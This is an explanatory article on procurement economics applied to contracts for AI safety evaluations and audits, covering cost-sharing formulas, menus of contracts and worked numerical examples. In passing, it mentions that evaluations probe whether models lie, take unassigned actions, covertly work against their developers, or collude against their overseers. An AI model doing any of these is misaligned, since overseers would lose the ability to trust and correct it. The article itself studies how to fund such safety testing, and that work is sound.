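# Adjustable outcome prices in contracts for unverified AI safety deliverables

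## The contract, the deliverable and what the buyer cannot see

An adjustable outcome price is paid when a supplier delivers an agreed piece of work, and it rises or falls with the cost of the work under a rule agreed in advance. The idea belongs to the economics of procurement, which studies buyers who order something with no market price from a supplier who knows its cost better than they do. Buyers of AI safety work are often in that position. A foundation, an AI developer or a regulator can describe the report it wants, but it usually does not know what a competent supplier would have to spend to produce it. After reading the report, the buyer may still not know whether the supplier did the work well.

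### Evaluations, audits and who buys them

The deliverable is the safety output that the buyer pays for, here either an evaluation of an AI system or an audit of the company that builds it. In an evaluation, researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They may want to know what the model can do, or whether it lies or takes actions nobody assigned to it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is of the first kind, the evaluator tries to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold of serious risk, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

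An audit covers more of the company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss the case for assessing the organisation behind a model rather than the individual model. Such an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules and whether its internal controls work, and may never test a model.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, distinguishes three kinds of work that outside evaluators do. In confirmation, the evaluator re-runs the developer's tests or checks its reasoning. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator applies methods of its own choosing. In supplementation, a specialist, such as a biosecurity expert, designs or staffs tests the developer could not manage alone. The distinction matters for pricing because a buyer can specify the scope of a confirmation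 job fairly exactly, whereas a robustness assessment is much less useful if the buyer dictates the method.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The work, up to 24 person-months, covered training, evaluations, internal use of models and the detectability of suspect reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller job, a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In both cases the parties fixed the duration and the subject, but an outsider could not work out from either description how much testing the buyer should get.

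Demand for such work is growing, partly because of legislation. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The revenue threshold for qualifying is $500 million in the preceding year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million each time after that.

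The other push came from developers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-level access to the company's systems, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Contracts followed quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Rozenshtein and Brundage also discuss insurers, investors and corporate purchasing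 departments as possible sources of demand, though for now these are mechanisms that advocates of auditing hope to use.

The developer being evaluated is often, but not always, the buyer. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Even when the developer does not pay, it affects the cost of the evaluation through the access it gives evaluators. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that OpenAI's assessors could not see internal messaging and were limited in which employees they could freely talk to. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. An evaluator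 working under such limits will need more hours to reach the same finding, or will reach a weaker one.

### The pricing rule and its neighbours

An outcome price is a sum the buyer pays on accepting a specified deliverable. An adjustable one also moves with cost, and in its simplest form the rule is

P = F + bC

Here P is the payment, F is a fixed sum, and C is the observed cost, which the supplier reports and the buyer can see in the accounts. The reimbursed share, b, is the fraction of each extra dollar of observed cost that the buyer pays; the supplier bears the remaining 1 − b. For illustration, suppose F is 180 and b is 0.4, with all amounts of money in thousands of dollars. If the observed cost is 300, the buyer pays 180 + 0.4 × 300 = 300 and the supplier breaks even. If it is 350, the buyer pays 320, so the buyer bears 20 of the overrun of 50 and the supplier bears 30.

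At one end of this range, b = 0 gives a fixed-price contract. The payment does not depend on observed cost, so the supplier keeps any savings and absorbs any overruns. At the other end, b = 1 gives a cost-reimbursement, or cost-plus, contract. The buyer pays all allowed cost plus the supplier's fee, F, so the supplier bears no risk and has no financial reason to economise.

A grant differs more in when the funder pays than in how much. The funder pays in advance, based on a proposal, and a recipient whose work disappoints normally keeps the money, even if it loses the next grant. With a prize, the sponsor pays after the work is done. The sponsor announces a sum and a standard, anyone may try, and only the entrant who meets the standard first or best is paid. Entrants cover their own costs, even if they lose, and a prize is of little use unless judges can tell a good entry from a bad one.

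*Paying for outcomes*, a guide from the Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford, distinguishes contracts that pay for social results, such as lasting employment, from those that pay for inputs, such as labour, or outputs, such as the number of transactions. By that standard, a finished evaluation is an output. The outcome people care about is that a catastrophe does not happen, and no one can write that into an acceptance test. An adjustable price also depends on input costs, so P = F + bC is a hybrid in which delivery triggers the payment and cost affects the amount.

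### Why value and cost do not settle the price

Buyers usually set an outcome price between two bounds. The upper bound is what the result is worth to the buyer, which is the most it should pay. The lower bound is the buyer's estimate of what delivery will cost the provider, including management and financing, which is the least a provider can accept. Where many providers compete, the Government Outcomes Lab suggests working down from the value and letting them bid at a discount. With a single provider, the buyer works up from the cost.

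For safety work, the lower bound is harder to estimate. The guide suggests estimating cost by asking the market, looking at what the service cost before, or comparing it with services that use similar resources. New kinds of evaluation have little cost history. The Frontier Model Forum reported in August 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous third-party assessments and that the field lacked technical standards, so two evaluations with the same title may involve very different amounts of work. More suppliers have signed contracts since then, but a few recent pilots are still a poor basis for a cost benchmark. The buyer therefore lacks the figure needed to work up from cost, while working down from value requires many bidders.

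The upper bound is loose as well, because value depends on who is paying. A developer that buys an audit only to comply with the Illinois law avoids penalties of at most $3 million per violation and any embarrassment a violation brings. The public has more at stake. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A regulator or foundation that tries to value an audit by the harm it might prevent has to multiply a very large loss by a small and disputed probability. If it concludes that an evaluation is worth anything up to $5 million, it still has little basis for choosing between an offer of $250,000 and one of $350,000, though that difference may determine whether a competent supplier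 takes the job.

### Three things the buyer does not know

The buyer is ignorant of several things at once, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The first thing the buyer cannot see is the supplier's underlying cost. An evaluator that already owns suitable test software and employs people who know the domain will spend less than one that has to build the software and recruit the staff. From here on, true cost means what a careful and economical supplier would have to spend. The buyer does not know this figure, so a supplier with low costs can claim to have high ones. The profit it keeps because the buyer cannot tell the difference is its information rent.

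The buyer also cannot easily see how hard the supplier tries to economise, for example by negotiating for cheaper computing time, dropping a line of testing that has stopped yielding anything, or automating a tedious scoring task. This effort is a burden on the supplier, and the accounts don't clearly show whether it was made. Cost padding is worse than a lack of effort. It occurs when a supplier raises its reported cost through needless spending or bills for work that nobody did.

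Finally, the buyer may not know the quality of the work. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repairs are the standard example, and dangerous-capability evaluations fit the description well. If an evaluator reports that a model gave no useful help with a weapon, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to draw it out, and the report can read the same either way. Even an honest and skilled evaluator has limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to conclude much from results beyond the settings in which the tests took place.

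Economists also distinguish what a buyer can observe from what it can verify. A fact is verifiable if the buyer could prove it to a court or an arbitrator, and a payment can depend only on verifiable facts. A developer's own engineers might read an evaluator's test logs and conclude that the testers barely tried. Without an accepted standard for how hard testers should try, the developer would struggle to prove it, and a clause that cuts the fee for "insufficient effort" would invite a dispute that neither side could win. A report's form is much easier to verify. The engrossed Illinois bill lists what an audit report must contain, including the names of the personnel, the methodology and the signature of the lead auditor. An arbitrator could quickly check for each of those, but would find it harder to judge whether the required "detailed assessment" of internal controls was thorough.

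Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a contract seen by the agency could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a term can make the work even harder to verify, because third parties may be unable to read the evidence they need to judge it.

"Unverified" can therefore refer to a deliverable's quality or its cost. From here on, it means that nobody has independently established the quality by the time payment is due. The remedies for the two problems have almost nothing in common. If the cost is in doubt, a buyer can inspect the accounts, make the supplier bear part of any overrun, or bring in rival bidders, but even confirming every invoice would not show whether the testers pressed the model hard. If the quality is in doubt, the buyer can pay for a re-check (an independent repetition of part of the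 work), but reproducing the result would not show whether the supplier overcharged. The buyer can also withhold later contracts from suppliers whose work turns out badly, or threaten penalties, though limited liability caps what a supplier can lose, and for a small nonprofit the cap may be the contract payment itself.

The two problems overlap when the reported cost is low. The supplier may have been thrifty or may have done less testing, and the buyer cannot tell which from the accounts alone.

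### Where safety work falls on the Stanford pricing map

*Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) rates consulting engagements on two scales and assigns a form of payment to each combination of high and low ratings. Outcome observability is how precisely the client can measure the result and attribute it to the consultant. Input cost observability is how precisely the client can see the true cost of the consultant's inputs.

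| | Outcome hard to observe | Outcome easy to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Input cost easy to observe** | Hours multiplied by a rate | Fixed fee for a defined scope |
| **Input cost hard to observe** | Flat retainer | Fee linked to results |

In the middle, where the client has partial information on both scales, they recommend a base fee plus a variable part. The reasoning rests on a standard result of contract theory, that pay should lean on whichever signal says more about the supplier's effort:

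weight on outcome ÷ weight on inputs = noise in cost signal ÷ noise in outcome signal

If the outcome signal is four times as noisy as the cost signal, measured by variance, the part of the fee tied to inputs should carry four times the weight of the part tied to outcomes. If both signals are very noisy, variable pay of either kind mostly shifts risk to the supplier, who will want compensation for it, so the fee should hardly vary.

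Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos did not study AI evaluations, so placing safety work on their map takes some inference. The horizontal position seems fairly clear. Evaluations and audits belong on the left, because the result that matters is avoided harm, and a year without harm is weak evidence that the evaluator did good work. Better measurement would not solve this problem. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos distinguish the noise in measuring a result from the difficulty of attributing it, and they argue that continuous data on a system's performance reduces only the noise.

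The two deliverables probably differ in cost transparency, the vertical scale. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos give traditional audits that rely on human labour as an example of transparent cost, with a known team, recorded hours and documented rates. An audit of a developer's compliance is similar, so it would fall in the top left corner. A capability evaluation may use automated agents, large amounts of computing and test suites that the supplier built earlier and reuses for several clients. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos argue that a supplier's internal use of AI makes its costs harder for clients to see, since the same report can now come from very different mixtures of staff time and machine time. That would move evaluations towards the bottom left, where they recommend a flat retainer. Audits would also move in that direction if auditors adopted the same tools.

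On this reading, P = F + bC runs down the left-hand side of the map, with a high b where the buyer can trust the cost figures and a b near zero where it cannot. This is a useful first guess, but it should not be relied on heavily, because effort has different effects in the two kinds of model. In the Stanford model, effort improves the work and hours are a rough sign of effort, so paying for inputs encourages diligence. In the procurement models behind the adjustable price, effort lowers the cost of the work, so reimbursing cost discourages it. A buyer of safety work wants both kinds of effort, but raising b encourages the first and discourages the second. The Stanford paper claims only "qualitative plausibility" from comparing its framework with public pricing practice. It also discloses that informal talks with Accenture executives helped to inspire the two scales, and that the Stanford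 lab behind it has received a general gift from the firm, which is now one of Anthropic's evaluators. It states that Accenture had no control over the work. The case for or against adjustable prices in AI safety therefore has to draw mainly on procurement theory and on practice in neighbouring markets.

### A numerical example

A small example illustrates most of the theory, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. A buyer wants one dangerous-capability evaluation. Without any effort to cut costs, the work would cost the supplier either 300 or 400. Only the supplier knows which, and the buyer considers the two equally likely. The buyer values the evaluation enough to want it from either type of supplier.

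The supplier can lower its cost by making an effort, e. Each unit of effort takes one unit off the cost, so the accounts will show

C = 300 − e or C = 400 − e

Effort is unpleasant or distracting for the supplier's managers and staff, and the supplier would pay up to e²/200 to avoid it. This burden never appears in the accounts, and it grows faster than the savings. An effort of 20 saves 20 at a burden of 2, while an effort of 100 saves 100 at a burden of 50. Each extra unit of effort saves 1 and adds about e/100 to the burden, so more effort is worthwhile until e reaches 100, which is the efficient level for both types of supplier.

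| | Low-cost supplier | High-cost supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before economising | 300 | 400 |
| Observed cost at efficient effort | 200 | 300 |
| Burden of effort | 50 | 50 |
| Full cost including effort | 250 | 350 |

The price must at least cover the supplier's full cost, but the buyer does not know whether that cost is 250 or 350. An offer of 300 would give a low-cost supplier 50 more than its full cost, and a high-cost supplier would refuse it. Even honest accounts would not show the buyer afterwards which type it had hired, because an observed cost of 300 could come from a high-cost supplier that worked hard to economise or a low-cost supplier that made no effort to.

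## How much of the observed cost the buyer should pay

Suppose for now that the supplier reports its spending truthfully and does the evaluation well. The buyer still has to choose the reimbursed share, b. A low b gives the supplier good reason to economise, but the buyer must then set F high enough to cover a high-cost supplier, which leaves a low-cost one with a large information rent. Economists have studied this conflict since the early 1980s. One of their main results is that a buyer can often do better by offering a choice of contracts than by setting a single b.

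### The share formula in US government contracts

US federal agencies, especially the defence department, have long used fixed-price incentive contracts, in which the price is adjustable up to a limit. The two sides negotiate four numbers before work starts. The target cost is what they expect the job to cost, and the target profit is what the supplier earns if the job costs exactly that much. The share ratio divides any difference between actual and target cost between the two sides. Under a 60/40 ratio, the buyer bears 60 cents of each dollar of overrun and keeps 60 cents of each dollar saved. The ceiling price is the most the buyer will pay.

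Take an evaluation with a target cost of 300, a target profit of 30, a 60/40 share ratio and a ceiling price of 360 (in thousands of dollars, as before). The target price is 330. Below the ceiling, the buyer pays

P = C + 30 + 0.4 × (300 − C) = 150 + 0.6C

This is the rule P = F + bC with F = 150 and b = 0.6. In general, F equals the target profit plus (1 − b) times the target cost. The payment reaches the ceiling when observed cost reaches

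300 + (360 − 330) ÷ 0.6 = 350

Contract negotiators call this the point of total assumption, because the supplier bears every dollar beyond it. From there on b is zero.

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract uses the same sharing formula but protects the supplier instead. The parties set a minimum fee, and usually a maximum one too. Once overruns reduce the fee to the minimum, the buyer pays all further allowed cost. With a minimum fee of 10, the buyer pays the same amount under both contracts for costs up to 350, and different amounts above that.

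| Observed cost | Payment with a ceiling of 360 | Supplier's profit | Payment with a minimum fee of 10 | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 300 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| 300 | 330 | 30 | 330 | 30 |
| 350 | 360 | 10 | 360 | 10 |
| 400 | 360 | −40 | 410 | 10 |

Neither formula sets the target cost, and a supplier has reason to argue for a high one because each extra 10 adds 4 to F. In the running example, a low-cost supplier offered the contract with the ceiling would make an effort of 40, spend 260, collect 306 and keep 38 after the burden of effort. A high-cost supplier would reduce its cost to 350, collect 360 and lose 2.5 after the burden of effort, so it would turn the job down. To attract both, the buyer would have to improve terms that are already generous to the low-cost supplier.

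### Laffont and Tirole's model

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) is the standard treatment of the problem. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) restates the model for a buyer who wants one unit of a good or service, a setup that fits the purchase of an evaluation.

In general form, the cost equation of the running example is

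C = θ − e

Here θ, the supplier's type, is the cost before economising (300 or 400 in the example). The burden of effort, e²/200 in the example, becomes ψ(e), which may be any function that rises ever faster with effort.

By an accounting convention, the buyer reimburses C in full and adds a net payment y, which may depend on C. The supplier's gain is therefore

U = y − ψ(e)

Two constraints limit what the buyer can do. Under the participation constraint, U must be at least zero for every type the buyer wants to hire, or that type will refuse. The truth-telling constraint applies when the supplier announces its type and the buyer responds with a target cost and a payment for meeting it. It requires that no type gain by announcing another type's cost. Real buyers rarely run contracts this way, but *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues,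 1987), a survey of this literature, explains why the buyer loses nothing by considering only arrangements in which the truth is the supplier's best answer. This result is known as the revelation principle.

Truth-telling is expensive for the buyer. A supplier that overstates its type by one dollar can hit the cost set for the type it claims with one dollar less effort, and so saves ψ′(e), the burden of the last unit. To make honesty pay, the buyer has to leave the cheaper supplier at least that much extra profit. Across the whole range of types this means

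U′(θ) = −ψ′(e)

If the highest-cost type earns no rent, the rent of any other type is the sum of these marginal burdens over all types with higher costs. So the more effort the buyer gets from high-cost suppliers, the more rent it must pay low-cost ones.

A buyer who knew θ would want the efficient effort, at which ψ′(e) = 1. A buyer who doesn't know θ stops earlier:

ψ′(e) = 1 − w × [G(θ) ÷ g(θ)] × ψ″(e)

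Here G(θ) is the probability that the supplier's type is θ or lower, g(θ) is the density at θ, and ψ″(e) is the rate at which the marginal burden rises. The weight w is how much the buyer minds leaving a dollar of profit with the supplier, and it equals 1 for a buyer who cares only about how much it pays. The ratio G ÷ g compares the suppliers who would collect extra rent with those who would supply the extra effort.

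A supplier with a reimbursed share b keeps 1 − b of every dollar it saves, so it works until ψ′(e) = 1 − b. The buyer can therefore produce the effort it wants by setting

b = w × [G(θ) ÷ g(θ)] × ψ″(e)

For the supplier with the lowest possible costs, G is zero, and so is b. That supplier should get a fixed price, because nobody has lower costs and so drawing full effort from it creates no rent for anyone else. In the usual cases, b rises with θ. The buyer accepts less cost-cutting from high-cost suppliers because the extra savings would be smaller than the extra rent it would have to pay low-cost suppliers.

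If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 300 and 400, the burden of effort stays at e²/200 and w = 1, the formula gives b = (θ − 300)/100. The buyer offers a menu that ranges from a fixed price of 300 to plain reimbursement, with many contracts in between, including one that pays 175 + 0.5C. A supplier of type 300 picks the fixed price, one of type 350 picks the half-share contract, and one of type 400 picks reimbursement. The expected payment is 333.3, compared with 350 if the buyer reimburses everyone or offers everyone a single fixed price.

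The buyer can offer a menu of this kind if the optimal net payment falls along a convex curve as cost rises. The buyer can then replace the curve with its tangents, each of which is a contract of the form P = F + bC. Evans also reports that such a menu still works when measured cost contains random errors, as long as both sides are risk-neutral. It generally does not if the supplier is risk-averse. A small nonprofit with one or two large contracts is probably risk-averse, so for many evaluators the right b is probably somewhat higher than these formulas give.

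### The numerical example, solved

In the earlier case with only two types, 300 and 400, equally likely, a buyer that knew which one it faced would pay the full cost at efficient effort, 250 or 350, for an average of 300. Any average payment above 300 comes from either too little economising or rent.

With a single fixed price, the buyer must offer 350 to be sure of a supplier. Both types of supplier make the efficient effort, but the low-cost type earns a rent of 100. Under full reimbursement, neither type earns a rent or cuts costs, so the buyer pays 300 or 400. The average is also 350, but only because of the numbers chosen.

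A single contract with b = 0.5 lies between these extremes. Each supplier keeps half of what it saves and makes an effort of 50, at a burden of 12.5. The high-cost supplier spends 350 and needs a payment of 362.5 to cover its spending and effort, which requires F = 187.5. The low-cost supplier spends 250, collects 312.5 and keeps 50 after the burden of effort. The expected payment is 337.5. Compared with the fixed price, the buyer loses 12.5 through weaker effort but saves 25 in expected rent. No other single value of b gives a lower expected payment in this example.

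The buyer gains more by offering a choice between a fixed price of 250 and full reimbursement. A high-cost supplier would lose 100 on the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement and costs the buyer 400. A low-cost supplier breaks even under either option, so adding a dollar to the fixed price is enough to make it choose that one. The expected payment is 325. The rent disappears because no supplier can profit by choosing reimbursement. However, the high-cost supplier makes no effort, which costs the buyer 25 on average.

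Net of rent, the best scheme recovers half of that 25, but it pays only at two exact cost levels, 262.5 if observed cost is 200 and 362.5 if it is 350. The high-cost supplier makes an effort of 50 and breaks even. The low-cost supplier makes an effort of 100 and keeps 12.5. It would earn the same 12.5 if it let its spending rise to 350 and collected 362.5. The expected payment is 312.5.

| Arrangement | Payment to low-cost supplier | Payment to high-cost supplier | Average full cost | Average rent | Expected payment |
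|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 350 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Full reimbursement | 300 | 400 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| 187.5 + 0.5C | 312.5 | 362.5 | 312.5 | 25 | 337.5 |
| Choice of 250 or reimbursement | 250 | 400 | 325 | 0 | 325 |
| Payment for exact costs only | 262.5 | 362.5 | 306.25 | 6.25 | 312.5 |

The last row is more a benchmark than a proposal. If the computing bill came in 5 higher than planned, the supplier's cost would be 205, and the schedule has no payment for that cost. The result also depends on how much money the low-cost supplier can waste. It needs only 300 without any effort, so it would have to spend 50 on things the work doesn't require to reach 350. If the buyer could prevent this waste, it could reduce the expected payment to almost 300. With menus of straight-line contracts, the lowest expected payment the buyer can get in this example is 325.

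Even the figure of 325 depends on the buyer keeping its word. When a supplier asks for reimbursement, it reveals that its costs are high, and the buyer would then like to replace the contract with a fixed price of 350, which saves 50 and leaves the supplier no worse off. But a low-cost supplier that expects this will refuse 250, ask for reimbursement and wait for the better offer. The buyer then pays 350 to everyone. Caillaud and colleagues explicitly assume the necessary commitment in their basic model, where both parties are fully bound once they sign.

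The example also assumes that both types would earn zero profit if they turned down the job. Good evaluators may have better options than weak ones, and Evans studies how this changes the menu. Suppose a low-cost supplier could earn 40 from another client. The buyer must then raise its fixed price from 250 to 290, and offering a choice between the fixed price and reimbursement costs 345 on average. The single contract with b = 0.5 still costs 337.5, because it already leaves the low-cost supplier 50. A better menu pairs the fixed price of 290 with a contract paying 152 + 0.6C, for an expected payment of 329. Because the buyer must leave the low-cost supplier a profit of 40 in any case, it can get some effort from the high-cost one without raising that profit. If the outside profit rose above 100, the fixed price would exceed 350, and high-cost suppliers would instead start claiming to have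 low costs.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR may also want the work done for its own sake. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Bureaucratic Firms* covers suppliers that value output as well as profit. For them, the best contract combines a fixed payment with partial reimbursement of cost. The reimbursed share falls as the supplier's attachment to output grows, because such a supplier is less inclined to exaggerate its cost. This would favour a lower b for a committed nonprofit, whereas protecting a small organisation from risk would favour a higher one.

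### If the buyer never sees the cost

The buyer must observe the cost C to get any of the savings described so far. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) solves the regulator's problem without that information. In its model, the firm reports its cost, and the regulator sets a price and a subsidy based on the report but cannot check it against any accounts.

The regulator's remaining option is to order less from a firm that claims high costs, so that a low-cost firm would lose business by exaggerating. An AI developer could do something similar by ordering tests in six domains if the evaluator claims low costs and in three if it claims high costs. This would reduce the rent the developer pays, but three domains would go untested whenever the evaluator's costs really were high.

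With one indivisible evaluation, the buyer can only name a price. An offer of 350 attracts both types, while an offer of 250 attracts only the low-cost type and leaves the buyer with nothing half the time. The higher offer is better if the evaluation is worth more than 450 to the buyer. Compared with a fixed price of 350, reliable accounts are worth 25 with the two-contract menu and 37.5 with the exact-cost scheme. A buyer who would have to spend 40 on accountants for reliable accounts should therefore offer 350 and ignore C.

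### How good a menu of two can be

The full Laffont–Tirole menu is long, and few buyers would want to explain it to a supplier. A buyer could instead let the supplier choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, found that this two-item menu achieves at least three-quarters of the expected savings that the best possible contract would, measured against reimbursing every supplier in full.

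The result holds when every cost in the range is equally likely and the burden of effort rises with the square of the saving. It also requires that the supplier know its type before signing and that the buyer know the range and the burden. In the version of the running example where types are spread evenly between 300 and 400, the buyer's best two-item menu offers a choice between a fixed price of 300 and reimbursement. Suppliers with types up to 350 take the fixed price. The expected payment is 337.5, which is 12.5 below full reimbursement. The complete menu saves 16.7, so the two-item menu captures exactly three-quarters of that saving, and this is one of the cases in which Rogerson's menu does worst under his assumptions. With only the two extreme types, which his assumption of equally likely costs excludes, it captures two-thirds (25 out of 37.5).

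Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, dropped the assumption that all costs are equally likely. Their distributions have a parameter, δ, that makes high costs more common as it rises above 1 and low costs more common as it falls below 1. When low costs are common, the two-item menu can capture well over 75% of the possible gain. When high costs are common and the range of costs is wide, it can capture very little. For example, the share is about 19% when δ is 4 and the range is ten times the largest net benefit from economising.

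A fixed price leads a supplier to make either the efficient effort or none. To get any effort from the many suppliers with fairly high costs, the buyer must raise the fixed price for everyone, including suppliers who would have accepted much less. Chu and Sappington therefore replace the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract, F + bC, and keep full reimbursement as the alternative. This pair always achieves more than 73% of the possible gain in their family of distributions, and over 80% in the bad case just described. With types spread evenly between 300 and 400, the buyer would set b at one-third and pay 335.2 on average, only slightly less than with Rogerson's menu.

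These percentages can mislead a buyer about the money involved. In the example's units, the bad case has types that run from 300 to 800 and average 700, and the best possible contract lowers the expected payment by only about 1.4. The simple menu saves about 0.3 of that, which is a small share, but full reimbursement was already close to the best the buyer could do. The loss is larger in intermediate cases. With types between 300 and 500 and δ at 2, the simple menu saves about 4.2 out of a possible 8.3, though even this is around 1% of the payment.

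### When the buyer misjudges the range of costs

All these calculations assume that the buyer knows how likely each cost is. A foundation buying the first evaluation of whether AI agents collude against their overseers does not have a reasonable idea of these probabilities, though a defence ministry buying its fortieth frigate may.

The table shows some consequences of a wrong guess in the running example. Each contract is designed for a 50% chance of a low-cost supplier, but the true chance varies.

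| Arrangement | True chance 20% | True chance 50% | True chance 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Full reimbursement | 380 | 350 | 320 |
| 187.5 + 0.5C | 352.5 | 337.5 | 322.5 |
| Choice of 250 or reimbursement | 370 | 325 | 280 |
| Payment for exact costs only | 342.5 | 312.5 | 282.5 |

If low-cost suppliers are rarer than the buyer thought, the two-item menu becomes expensive. The buyer does better with a fixed price of 350 once the true chance that a supplier is low-cost falls below one in three.

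A mistake about the range is more serious than a mistake about the odds. Suppose expensive suppliers have a type of 450. Even at efficient effort their full cost is 400, so they reject the fixed price of 350. They also reject the half-share contract and the exact-cost scheme, and the buyer gets no evaluation. They accept reimbursement, and the buyer pays 450. This may be the best argument for keeping a reimbursement option on the menu for a new kind of evaluation, because the buyer still gets the work if it has underestimated the highest cost. The buyer needs enough budget to cover the payment, and a cap on reimbursement would bring back the risk of refusal.

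Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, offers a more formal defence. The buyer in his model does not know the supplier's preferences for cost reduction (which correspond to the burden e²/200 in the example) and cannot assign probabilities to what they might be. He shows that a menu of one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursement contract minimises the largest expected payment the buyer could face across all those preferences. Other schemes sometimes match that maximum, but none does at least as well as the menu in every case and better in some.

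This helps a buyer of evaluations, who knows very little about how hard it is for an evaluator's managers to cut costs. But Garrett's result answers only part of the objection, because it covers uncertainty about effort, and the doubt in the table above was about the odds of each cost. A buyer with the wrong odds can still set the fixed price at the wrong level.

*Procurement without Priors*, by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, deals with costs more directly. The buyer in their model has no beliefs about the supplier's cost. She pays the supplier a constant fraction of what the purchase is worth to her, which guarantees her a positive fraction of the greatest surplus the trade could produce, whatever the cost. She chooses the fraction she pays based on her own demand, which she knows.

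That last condition is awkward in AI safety, where the value of an evaluation is as disputed as its cost. A foundation that values an evaluation at 1,000 and shares 35% of the value pays 350. If it convinces itself that the evaluation is worth 5,000, it pays 1,750 for the same report. The mechanism also works better when the buyer can vary how much she orders. For a single evaluation, a fraction of value is a fixed price, and a supplier whose full cost is higher will decline the contract.

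A middle course may suit buyers who have some idea of cost but would not rely heavily on it. *Robust Procurement Design* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) models a buyer who has a conjecture about value and cost but does not fully trust it. She first limits her options to mechanisms that protect her if the conjecture is wrong, and uses the conjecture only to choose among those. An evaluation buyer could follow the same order without the mathematics. It would first make sure that a competent supplier with unexpectedly high costs would still take the job, then set the fixed price by its best guess.

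### Evidence from French city buses

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much suppliers economise when they keep the savings. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, estimated the effect for urban transport in France, where a single operator runs each city's network under contract with the local authority. Some operators received a fixed payment and others had their costs reimbursed. The data cover 59 networks from 1985 to 1993 in urban areas of more than 100,000 people, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille.

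Fixed-price contracts reduce costs, even though average cost was 30% higher under them than under cost-plus contracts. Gagnepain and Ivaldi attribute the higher average to differences of scale between the networks, and they use a cost model to remove those differences. The model relates operating cost to output, wages, other input prices and fleet size. It also includes inefficiency in the use of labour and managers' effort to offset it, neither of which the authority or the researchers can see. In the model, managers on fixed-price contracts choose their effort by weighing its burden against the savings, while managers on cost-plus contracts make no effort.

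On these estimates, an average operator's cost per unit of output was 3.97 francs under a fixed price and 4.13 francs under cost-plus, a difference of about 4%. The 16 networks with the least excess cost all had fixed-price contracts. All but four of the next 21 had cost-plus contracts, with costs about 4% above the efficient level, although their underlying inefficiency was almost the same as in the first group. The least efficient networks had both kinds of contract, and Gagnepain and Ivaldi conclude that inefficiency in these networks was too severe for a fixed price to correct.

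The comparison is fair only if authorities did not give fixed-price contracts to operators that were already efficient. Gagnepain and Ivaldi argue that they did not, because authorities renewed contracts automatically, operators did not compete openly before 1993, and only 1.1% of arrangements changed from one form to the other. A statistical test also led them to conclude that underlying efficiency did not differ between the two groups. However, one of the two parameters they allowed to differ between contract types is more than twice its standard error, which weakens that conclusion. The model also assumes that cost-plus managers make no effort, so it attributes the gap between otherwise similar networks to effort. It is therefore safer to treat the 4% as a plausible size for the effect than as proof of what caused it.

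The running example assumed that a supplier could take 100 off a cost of 300 or 400. If savings in AI evaluation were about four per cent, the efficient saving would be only 14 on the average cost of 350. With the same two types, a fixed price that attracts both would have to be 393, while full reimbursement would still cost 350 on average and Rogerson's menu would cost 346.5. The buyer would gain little from any incentive, because it would be paying for a cost gap of 100 to obtain savings of 14.

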